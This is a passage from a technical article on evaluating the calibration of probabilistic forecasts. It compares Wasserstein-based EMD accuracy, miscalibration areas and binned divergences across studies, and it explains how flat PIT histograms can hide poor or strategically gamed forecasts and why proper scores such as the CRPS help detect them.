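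An index of 0.44 also means that the forecast median is wrong, which they do not discuss. Forecasts with the right median never have an index below 0.5. Suppose that a share p of the outcomes, less than half, falls below the forecast median. W1 is largest when these outcomes have PIT values just below 1/2 and all the others have PIT values of 1. W1 is then (1 − p)/2, and the index is p. The same holds with the sides reversed, so the index is never lower than the smaller of the two shares.

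With random matching, at least half of the gauges had no more than 44% of their outcomes on one side of the forecast median. These forecasts were biased as well as too narrow. Normal forecasts with the right mean and 29% coverage would have scored about 0.64. The bias need not come from the matching, because if an ensemble shrinks around a mean that was already slightly wrong, the same error in flow becomes a larger error in PIT values. On the Kitakami river, which has 235 gauges upstream, all the models overestimated the flow, but only the randomly matched ensembles were so narrow that they lay entirely above it.

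### Calibration error in machine learning

In machine learning, Dheur and Ben Taieb define the probabilistic calibration error (PCE) as

PCE = (1/M) × Σ |a_j − F̂(a_j)|^p

where a₁ to a_M are evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1 and F̂(a) is the share of PIT values at or below a. With p = 1, the version they use, this approximates W1. With p = 2 it approximates half the energy distance, since they do not take a root.

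With few levels, the result depends on whether the list includes 0 and 1, where the gap is always 0. For the tilted histogram, the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 give 0.092. Adding the level 1 gives 0.0825, the same as the histogram formula, and adding 0 as well gives 0.075. With 99 levels or more, the choice hardly affects the result.

Their 2023 study is a useful record of how well small neural networks were calibrated on tabular data. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units and predicted either a mixture of three normal distributions, trained with one of two scores, or a set of 64 quantiles. For each of the 57 datasets, the researchers used 65% of the data for training, 10% for choosing settings, 15% for recalibration and 10% for testing, and averaged the error over five random splits.

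They then compared each average with 10,000 simulated results for a calibrated forecaster. For the mixtures trained with the logarithmic score, they report a p-value of zero for most datasets, meaning the real error exceeded every simulated one. But they also report rejecting calibration for only 11 datasets at the 1% level, with Holm's correction for 57 tests. These statements can't both be right, because Holm's correction rejects every hypothesis with a p-value of zero. Perhaps 11 is the number of datasets that passed. If so, well over half of the models were miscalibrated, rather than about a fifth. The paper's summary, "a significant number", is consistent with either share.

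The datasets also varied greatly in how precisely they could measure calibration. The smallest had 135 training cases, which leaves about 21 for testing. With 21 outcomes, even a calibrated forecaster has an average W1 of 0.068 by chance.

Recalibration, which uses the CDF of held-out PIT values to correct each new forecast, calibrates forecasts better than training penalties do. The difference in PCE was significant for all three kinds of model. One of the penalties was W1, calculated from sorted PIT values with the same targets as the alpha index, i/(N + 1). Adding a penalty to a recalibrated model did not significantly improve its calibration further.

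The comparison was somewhat uneven because Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the strength of each penalty so that the CRPS on validation data rose by no more than 10%, but set no such limit for recalibration. Recalibration with a step-shaped CDF also made the logarithmic score infinitely bad, because the forecast density is zero between the steps. A smooth version avoided this.

They explain why recalibration works by linking it to conformal prediction, a method that adjusts forecasts using past errors. The two methods are identical if one divides by N + 1 instead of N when estimating the CDF from N held-out cases. The chance that a new outcome falls below the adjusted a-quantile is then (N + 1)a, rounded up to a whole number, divided by N + 1. With 99 held-out cases and a = 0.9, this is exactly 90%. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it may not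 hold if conditions change.

### Miscalibration area, with and without folding

Chemists and materials scientists often plot a calibration curve, which shows the share of outcomes below the forecasts' p-quantile for every p from 0 to 1. This curve is the CDF of the PIT values. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (Pernot, 2022) describes the area between the curve and the diagonal as the miscalibration area, which is the same quantity as W1.

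Pernot questions a method's calibration when the area exceeds half the area of a 95% confidence band around the curve. In large samples of n independent forecasts, this limit is about 0.77/√n. A calibrated forecaster's area exceeds 0.58/√n only one time in twenty, so the rule is more lenient than an ordinary 5% test. He also reports a "calibration error", the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. Because the squared gaps are summed rather than averaged, the error grows with the number of levels. For the tilted histogram, it is 0.29 with ten levels and 0.91 with a hundred.

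There is another way to draw the calibration curve. Instead of the share of outcomes below a quantile, one can plot the share inside the central prediction interval that should contain a proportion p of them. This interval runs from the (1 − p)/2 quantile to the (1 + p)/2 quantile, and an outcome with PIT value z lies inside it when

|2z − 1| ≤ p

The curve is then the CDF of |2z − 1| instead of z, which is equivalent to folding the histogram in the middle and stretching it back to the full interval. Pernot mentions this version but sets it aside because intervals with low coverage are of little practical interest.

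Folding adds the bars at equal distances from the centre. In the tilted histogram, the first and tenth bars are 0.055 and 0.145, the second and ninth are 0.065 and 0.135, and every such pair adds to 0.2. So the folded histogram is flat and the area is 0, even though the forecasts are too low.

By contrast, when an error of width leaves the histogram symmetric, folding loses no information and the stretching doubles every distance, so the central-interval area is twice W1.

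Normal forecasts with a pure bias of b standard deviations have a simple formula too. The average of |2z − 1| is the probability that a standard normal draw Z′ is closer to 0 than Z + b, where Z is another standard normal draw. This happens when Z + b − Z′ and Z + b + Z′ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability q = Φ(b/√2), so the average is q² + (1 − q)². Bias lowers the coverage of every central interval, so the area is the amount by which this average exceeds 1/2:

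central-interval area = 2(q − ½)² = 2 × W1²

A small bias therefore almost disappears:

| Fault | W1 | Central-interval area |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.3 standard deviations | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| Bias of 1 | 0.260 | 0.135 |
| Too narrow by a factor of 1.3 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Too narrow by a factor of 3 | 0.148 | 0.295 |
| All PIT values in the middle | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half at each end | 0.25 | 0.5 |
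| All at one end | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The central-interval version is suitable if the only question is whether prediction intervals have the right coverage. It cannot replace W1 for a retailer who orders stock at the 90th percentile. Also, 1 minus twice the central-interval area is not EMD accuracy. Papers that report a "miscalibration area" should specify which curve the area was computed from.

### Turbulence models outside their training data

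In a recent engineering study, the choice of curve greatly changes what the numbers mean. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, tested methods that attach an uncertainty to each prediction of a turbulence model. A turbulence closure is the part of a fluid simulation that stands in for turbulent motion too complex to compute directly. They generated their data from a known formula, so they knew the right answer for every input. In each of two tests, they trained the methods on one region of inputs and then examined predictions beyond it:

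| Method | Miscalibration area, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (separately trained networks) | 0.138 | 0.116 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (one network with random parts switched off) | 0.485 | 0.439 |
| Stochastic variational inference (random draws of a network's weights) | 0.111 | 0.127 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.363 | 0.289 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.285 | 0.139 |

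The uncertainty of the Gaussian process, a statistical method that does not use a neural network, grew with distance from the training data. Grogan and colleagues judged deep ensembles the best overall for uncertainty. Variational inference had a better miscalibration area in the first test, but they gave more weight to the logarithmic score, which was best for deep ensembles in both tests.

If the 0.485 for Monte Carlo dropout were an ordinary W1, the limit derived for the river forecasts would require at least 97% of the true values to lie on the same side of the predicted median. If it comes from central intervals, it only means that nearly all the true values lay outside nearly all the intervals. The second explanation seems more likely, since Monte Carlo dropout had the largest errors in that test and the smallest stated uncertainty. The deep ensemble's 0.138 would match unbiased normal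 forecasts whose width is wrong by a factor of about 1.6 if it comes from central intervals, or about 2.7 if it is an ordinary W1.

### Does the area confuse spread with shape?

Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, advise against relying on the miscalibration area. Their field uses machine learning to predict atomic energies and forces, and they define uncertainty as the variance of a prediction. Two distributions with the same variance can have different CDFs if one is skewed or has heavier tails, so the area mixes errors of spread with errors of shape.

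This effect can be sizeable. Suppose the true errors have a standard deviation of 1 and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. A forecaster who issues normal distributions with standard deviation 1 gets the variance exactly right, but W1 is still 0.037, the same as when the errors are normal and the forecasts are too wide by a factor of 1.27. It would be misleading to call the forecasts in the Laplace case too wide or too narrow, because their 50% intervals contain 61% of outcomes while their 95% intervals contain slightly too few, at 94%.

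Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the forecaster issued a whole distribution. A forecaster who did is responsible for its shape, and a retailer who orders at the 90th percentile loses money if that percentile is wrong, whatever the reason. But many atomistic models supply only a prediction and a variance. The analyst then assumes a normal distribution to calculate PIT values, so the area partly measures how well that assumption holds.

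Grasselli and colleagues prefer to compare the squared errors with the stated variances. In its simplest form, this means averaging the ratio

α² = average of (error² / stated variance)

(unrelated to the alpha index) and multiplying every variance by it. They also recommend grouping predictions by stated variance and comparing the two quantities within each group.

The same ratio can separate errors of spread from errors of shape. If the forecasts are unbiased and their widths are all wrong by the same factor, rescaling the variances by α² corrects the spread, and any remaining area comes from the shape. Normal forecasts that are too narrow by a factor of 1.5 have a W1 of 0.063, which falls to 0 after rescaling. In the Laplace example, α² is already 1, so W1 stays at 0.037.

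The variance ratio has a similar weakness, because it mixes spread with bias. Suppose normal forecasts are too low by one true standard deviation, and their stated standard deviation is √2 times the true one. In units of the true variance, the average squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, and the stated variance is also 2. The ratio is therefore 1, the same as under perfect calibration, although W1 is 0.22 and the mean PIT value is 0.72. Checking the average error as well would reveal the bias.

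## What a flat histogram does not show, and how the scores can be gamed

Correct forecasts give a flat calibration histogram, but so do many poor ones. A forecaster can also distort forecasts to make the histogram flatter. Both problems matter to anyone who uses EMD accuracy to choose between forecasters.

### Flat histograms from forecasts that ignore the data

In the scores tutorial, each day's outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean drawn that day from a standard normal distribution. The ideal forecaster knows each day's mean. Another forecaster ignores it and forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. This is the long-run distribution of the outcomes, because the variance of the daily means adds to the variance around them. Each outcome is therefore a random draw from the forecast, so the PIT values are uniform.

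The table compares these two with the tutorial's other forecasters. The last column is the long-run average of the CRPS, for which lower is better:

| Forecaster | EMD accuracy | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Knows each day's mean | 1 | 0.564 |
| Too narrow by a factor of 1.3 | 0.92 | 0.573 |
| Too wide by a factor of 1.3 | 0.92 | 0.575 |
| Too high or too low by 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.589 |
| Always issues the long-run distribution | 1 | 0.798 |

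The long-run forecaster ties with the ideal one for the best EMD accuracy but has the worst CRPS by a wide margin.

*Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches for The Rubin Observatory* (Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve programs that estimate a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from its brightness in six colour bands. The test used 399,356 realistic simulated galaxies. One program, trainZ, was a deliberately absurd control that gave every galaxy the same distribution, that of the redshifts in the training data. It beat the eleven real programs on every measure based on the CDF of the PIT values, including the Cramér-von Mises statistic.

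A different measure, the conditional density estimation loss, revealed how poor trainZ's forecasts were. This loss estimates, up to a constant, the squared difference between each galaxy's forecast density and the true one, so lower is better. The best program scored −10.60, and trainZ came last with −0.83. ANNz2, whose training in effect rewarded good PIT values, was one of the two best real programs on the PIT measures but ninth of the twelve on this loss.

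### Errors that cancel

Opposite errors in two groups of forecasts can also produce a flat histogram. Suppose the forecasts for shop A are too low and give the tilted histogram, while those for shop B are too high and give its mirror image. Each set of forecasts has an EMD accuracy of 0.835. If both shops have the same number of forecasts, the combined histogram is flat and scores 1, although the retailer regularly orders too little for shop A and too much for shop B.

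Errors in forecast width cancel almost as well. If normal forecasts are too narrow by a factor of 1.3 on half of the days and too wide by the same factor on the other half, they score about 0.99 overall but only 0.92 on either half alone.

The plots that Wick and colleagues made of the Walmart forecasts, which they call inverse quantile profile plots, can reveal such errors. Each plot shows the share of outcomes below several of the forecasts' quantiles, separately for each value of a variable such as the shop. A horizontal line marks the share that calibrated forecasts would have at each level. For the two shops, the shares are:

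| Level | Shop A | Shop B | Both shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.145 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.945 | 0.9 |

Shop A's points all lie below their lines and shop B's all lie above, which is the pattern bias produces. If forecasts are too narrow, the points for low levels instead lie above their lines and those for high levels lie below.

Wick and colleagues allow the data to be split by any variable whose value is known when the forecast is made. Without this condition, an analyst could split the data by actual sales, and even perfect forecasts would look biased because the days with the highest sales naturally have high PIT values.

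A profile plot can also expose the long-run forecaster, but only if the analyst splits the days by a variable related to the daily mean. On days when the mean is above 0, 25% of outcomes fall below that forecaster's median, and on the other days 75% do.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer forecasts in each group. With 100 independent forecasts in a group, the share of outcomes below the forecast 90th percentile has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A plot with 50 shops and six levels has 300 points, and several of them will be far from their lines by chance.

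### Conditional calibration

A flat histogram shows that forecasts are right on average over all occasions. Conditional calibration requires them to be right within groups of occasions too. The strongest version that Gneiting and Resin discuss is auto-calibration, which requires outcomes to follow a particular distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. Auto-calibration guarantees a flat histogram, but the reverse is not true.

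One of their examples has three possible outcomes, which we can call low, medium and high demand. The forecaster issues each of these three forecasts equally often:

| Forecast (low, medium, high) | What happens (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

All three forecasts are wrong, but their errors cancel, so the histogram is flat. For example, the share of PIT values below 0.25 is 25% for the first forecast, 10% for the second and 40% for the third, which averages 25%. The forecasts also get the overall frequencies right, since each level of demand occurs a third of the time. But when this forecaster gives medium demand a 25% chance, it happens only 10% of the time. With only two possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain, errors cannot cancel this way, and a flat histogram does imply auto-calibration.

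A forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes is still auto-calibrated, because the outcomes do follow that distribution. Detecting that a forecaster has ignored useful information requires either that information or a measure that rewards narrower forecasts.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* points out that a flat histogram can also hide errors in forecasts of extreme events. The top tenth of a temperature histogram mixes the hottest summer days with mild winter days, so errors on the hottest days can go unnoticed. Tests of tail calibration use only outcomes above a fixed threshold, such as 35 degrees, and compare them with the part of each forecast above that threshold.

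### Sharpness

A flat histogram does not show how sharp the forecasts are. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecasts and does not depend on the outcomes. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that uniform PIT values do not penalise forecasts for being too diffuse. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest calibrated forecasts.

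They simulated 10,000 outcomes the same way as the scores tutorial and added two more forecasters. The "unfocused" forecaster averages the correct distribution with a copy shifted one standard deviation up or down at random. "Hamill's" forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised a similar example, picks at random from three faulty forecasts: one too high by half a standard deviation, one too low by the same amount, and one too wide by a factor of 1.3.

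| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

(The logarithmic score here has a minus sign, so lower is better in both of the last columns.)

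All four histograms look flat. Hamill's forecaster is not quite calibrated, but the CDF of its PIT values never differs from the diagonal by more than 0.0032, so its long-run EMD accuracy is at least 0.993. The differences that can't be seen in the histograms are visible in the interval widths, and both scores give the same ranking as the widths.

However, the sharpest forecaster with a flat histogram is not always the best. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that have a flat histogram and less variance than the true distributions. Suppose the outcomes are normal with mean 0, and their standard deviation alternates between 1 on volatile days and 0.25 on calm days. On volatile days the forecaster issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.5, and on calm days the same shape at half the width. These forecasts are too narrow on volatile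 days and too wide on calm ones, and the errors cancel exactly in the histogram. The average variance of the forecasts is 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions. The CRPS, for which lower is better, still favors the true distributions, averaging 0.353 for them and 0.361 for the forecasts.

### Proper divergences

The CRPS and the logarithmic score are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the distribution they believe in. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues extend this idea to divergences between a forecast distribution and a set of observations. A divergence is proper if, for observations drawn from a distribution G, no forecast has a smaller expected divergence than G itself.

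W1 fails this requirement. Suppose G is uniform between 0 and 1 and there is one observation, y. The W1 distance between the uniform forecast and y is the average distance from y to a point in the interval, and its expected value is 1/3. A forecaster who puts all the probability at 1/2 has a distance of |y − 1/2|, which averages only 1/4. In simulations with k observations, a forecast with equal probability on k evenly spaced points also scored better than the uniform forecast for every k up to 25. In this setting, forecasters can improve their expected W1 score by making their forecasts too narrow.

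The KL divergence and the integrated quadratic distance are both proper because they equal the forecast's average logarithmic score and average CRPS, respectively, minus a term that the forecaster cannot influence. The forecast with the best expected score therefore also has the smallest expected divergence. With one observation, the honest uniform forecast has an expected integrated quadratic distance of 1/6, compared with 1/4 for the forecast concentrated at 1/2.

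*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) describes a related problem in machine learning. A model trained to minimise its Wasserstein distance from small samples can learn the wrong distribution, but the Cramér distance, also called the integrated quadratic distance, has unbiased gradients.

### Gaming W1 and the energy distance

These results do not apply directly to calibration histograms. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compare a distribution the forecaster chooses with observations the forecaster cannot affect. In a calibration histogram, the uniform distribution is fixed and the forecaster affects the sample, because the PIT values depend on the forecasts.

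With a single PIT value z, the W1 distance from uniform is (z² + (1 − z)²)/2, so

EMD accuracy = 2z(1 − z)

An honest forecaster's z is uniform, which gives an expected accuracy of 1/3. A forecaster can issue a distribution so wide that any plausible outcome falls close to its median, which makes both z and the accuracy almost exactly 1/2. W1 rewards forecasts that are too wide here, the opposite of its effect in the previous example.

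For the energy distance, we can find the best strategy for any number of forecasts. Suppose the n PIT values are independent and all have the same CDF, H. The share of them at or below t has mean H(t) and variance H(t)(1 − H(t))/n, so its expected squared difference from t is

(H − t)² + H(1 − H)/n

Honest forecasts have H = t, which makes the first term zero and leaves t(1 − t)/n. Moving H slightly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, lowers the second term by more than it raises the first. Setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives

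H(t) = (t − 1/(2n)) / (1 − 1/n)

This rises linearly from 0 at t = 1/(2n) to 1 at t = 1 − 1/(2n). The best H is 0 below that interval and 1 above it, so the optimal PIT values are uniform on the interval. For n = 1 the interval is the single point 1/2.

To produce such values, the forecaster gives a probability of 1/(2n) to impossibly low outcomes and the same to impossibly high ones, and scales down the honest forecast so that the total is still 1. With ten forecasts, that means putting 5% at each end. The expected energy distance falls from 1/(3n) to 1/(3n) − 1/(6n²), a relative reduction of 1/(2n). This is 50% for one forecast, 5% for ten and 0.05% for a thousand, so the incentive becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

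W1 has no equally simple solution for every number of forecasts n. With two forecasts, the best strategy lowers the expected W1 from 0.229 to 0.202. In large samples, the reduction is approximately 2/(9n) of the expected W1 under honest forecasting, or about 0.2% with 100 forecasts.

Half the energy distance of a calibration histogram has the same formula as the integrated quadratic distance, but it can be gamed because the forecaster can reduce its variance term, H(1 − H)/n. The integrated quadratic distance is proper when it compares a forecast with observations, because the variance then comes from the outcomes and is the same whatever the forecast.

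### Why the binned divergences resist this kind of gaming

The KL and JS divergences from uniform do not reward wider forecasts. Each is a sum with one term per bin, and each term is the same convex function f of the bar's height. Suppose a PIT value falls in a certain bin with probability q. The number of values in the bin, m, is then binomial, and the expected term is the average of f(m/n). The second derivative of this average with respect to q is n(n − 1) times the average of

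f((j + 2)/n) − 2f((j + 1)/n) + f(j/n)

where j is binomial with n − 2 trials. Because f is convex, this expression is never negative, so the expected term is a convex function of q. The probabilities of the K bins must add up to 1, and by Jensen's inequality a sum of identical convex functions is then smallest when all the probabilities are equal. Honest forecasts make each of them 1/K, so no other forecasts have a lower expected KL or JS divergence. The same argument works for the chi-squared statistic.

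Honest forecasts have the best expected value, but so do the long-run forecaster's, because both have uniform PIT values. With one forecast, the expected divergence is the same whatever the forecaster does, because one bin always holds the only PIT value.

### Filling the gaps

A forecaster can game all four measures at once by treating each forecast differently. Suppose the first of ten forecasts puts 5% of the probability on impossibly low values and 95% on impossibly high ones. Its PIT value is 0.05 whatever happens. The second forecast puts 15% on low values, the third 25%, and so on up to 95%. Each of the ten bins then contains exactly one PIT value, so the KL and JS divergences are both 0. With 1,000 forecasts made in the same way, the EMD accuracy is 0.9995, compared with 0.980 for an average honest forecaster, even though the forecasts contain no information.

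A forecaster who sees earlier PIT values can game the scores more subtly. If the top bin has too few values, the forecaster can make the next forecast a little too low, which makes a high PIT value more likely. Each forecast looks reasonable, but the histogram becomes flatter than we would expect by chance.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly for forecasts of yes-or-no events. They call a calibration measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) gives an example in which an honest forecaster's total distance from calibration grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number.

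*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) separates the incentive to cancel earlier errors from the incentive to hedge by exaggerating one's uncertainty. Scoring a random subset of the forecasts can remove the incentive to cancel errors, but not the incentive to hedge. Random subsets would also help with calibration histograms. If an analyst scored a random tenth of the 1,000 artificial forecasts, the average W1 would be only about 5% lower than for honest forecasts.

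*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) reports that all previously known calibration measures for yes-or-no events can reward dishonesty, even when forecasters submit all their forecasts before seeing any outcomes. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, groups cases with the same forecast and compares that forecast with how often the event happened. In one of the paper's examples, the true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Honest forecasts then put each case in its own group, and the error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 50% has an error close to 0 in a large sample.

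Hartline and colleagues' own measure splits the forecasts at a random threshold, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two totals and averages over all thresholds. It is truthful because the part of its expected value that comes from chance depends only on the true probabilities, as in the integrated quadratic distance. But this works only if the forecaster sees no outcomes until all the forecasts are made. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when forecasts and outcomes alternate, no measure that meets a very weak requirement for telling calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can be exactly truthful, even if the outcomes are independent.

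Gap-filling makes the next PIT value more likely to fall in a bin that has too few, so an analyst can look for it by testing whether successive values are independent. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* attributes the term "complete calibration", for PIT values that are both uniform and independent, to Mitchell and Wallis. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that when forecasts are made several steps ahead, neighbouring PIT values may depend on each other even if the forecasts are honest. The analyst therefore has to compare values at least that many steps apart.

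A histogram can also be suspiciously flat. With ten bins and many honest, independent forecasts, the chi-squared statistic averages 9 and falls below 1.15 only about once in a thousand samples. For the artificial forecasts, the statistic is 0.

### Reporting a proper score as well

These objections may matter less when the histogram is used only for diagnosis, since a retailer checking its own model gains nothing by fooling itself. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues similarly concede that concerns about improper divergences may not apply to testing. The objections are stronger when the score decides who wins a contest or a contract. They also still apply when software automatically chooses a model by its EMD accuracy, because a forecaster like trainZ can win without anyone intending to cheat.

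Reporting a proper score, such as the CRPS, beside the histogram solves most of the problem. Suppose the forecaster who fills one bin after another is forecasting temperature, with −100 and 100 degrees as the impossible values. If the first forecast puts 5% probability on −100 and 95% on 100, and the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, the CRPS is 72.5 degrees. Honest normal forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 degrees average 1.1 degrees.

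The CRPS alone is not enough either, because it does not show why one forecaster does better than another. Gneiting and Resin split the average of a proper score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones, and uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. They apply the same split to the squared error of two models that predict the size of a butterfly population:

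| Model | Squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | 0.263 | 0.031 | 0.461 | 0.693 |
| Ridge regression | 0.224 | 0.033 | 0.502 | 0.693 |

Ridge regression has a smaller squared error because it discriminates better, even though its miscalibration is slightly larger. These predictions are single numbers, so they have no calibration histogram, but the same can happen with forecasts of full distributions. A forecaster with a slightly less even histogram may be the better choice if its forecasts distinguish busy days from quiet ones.
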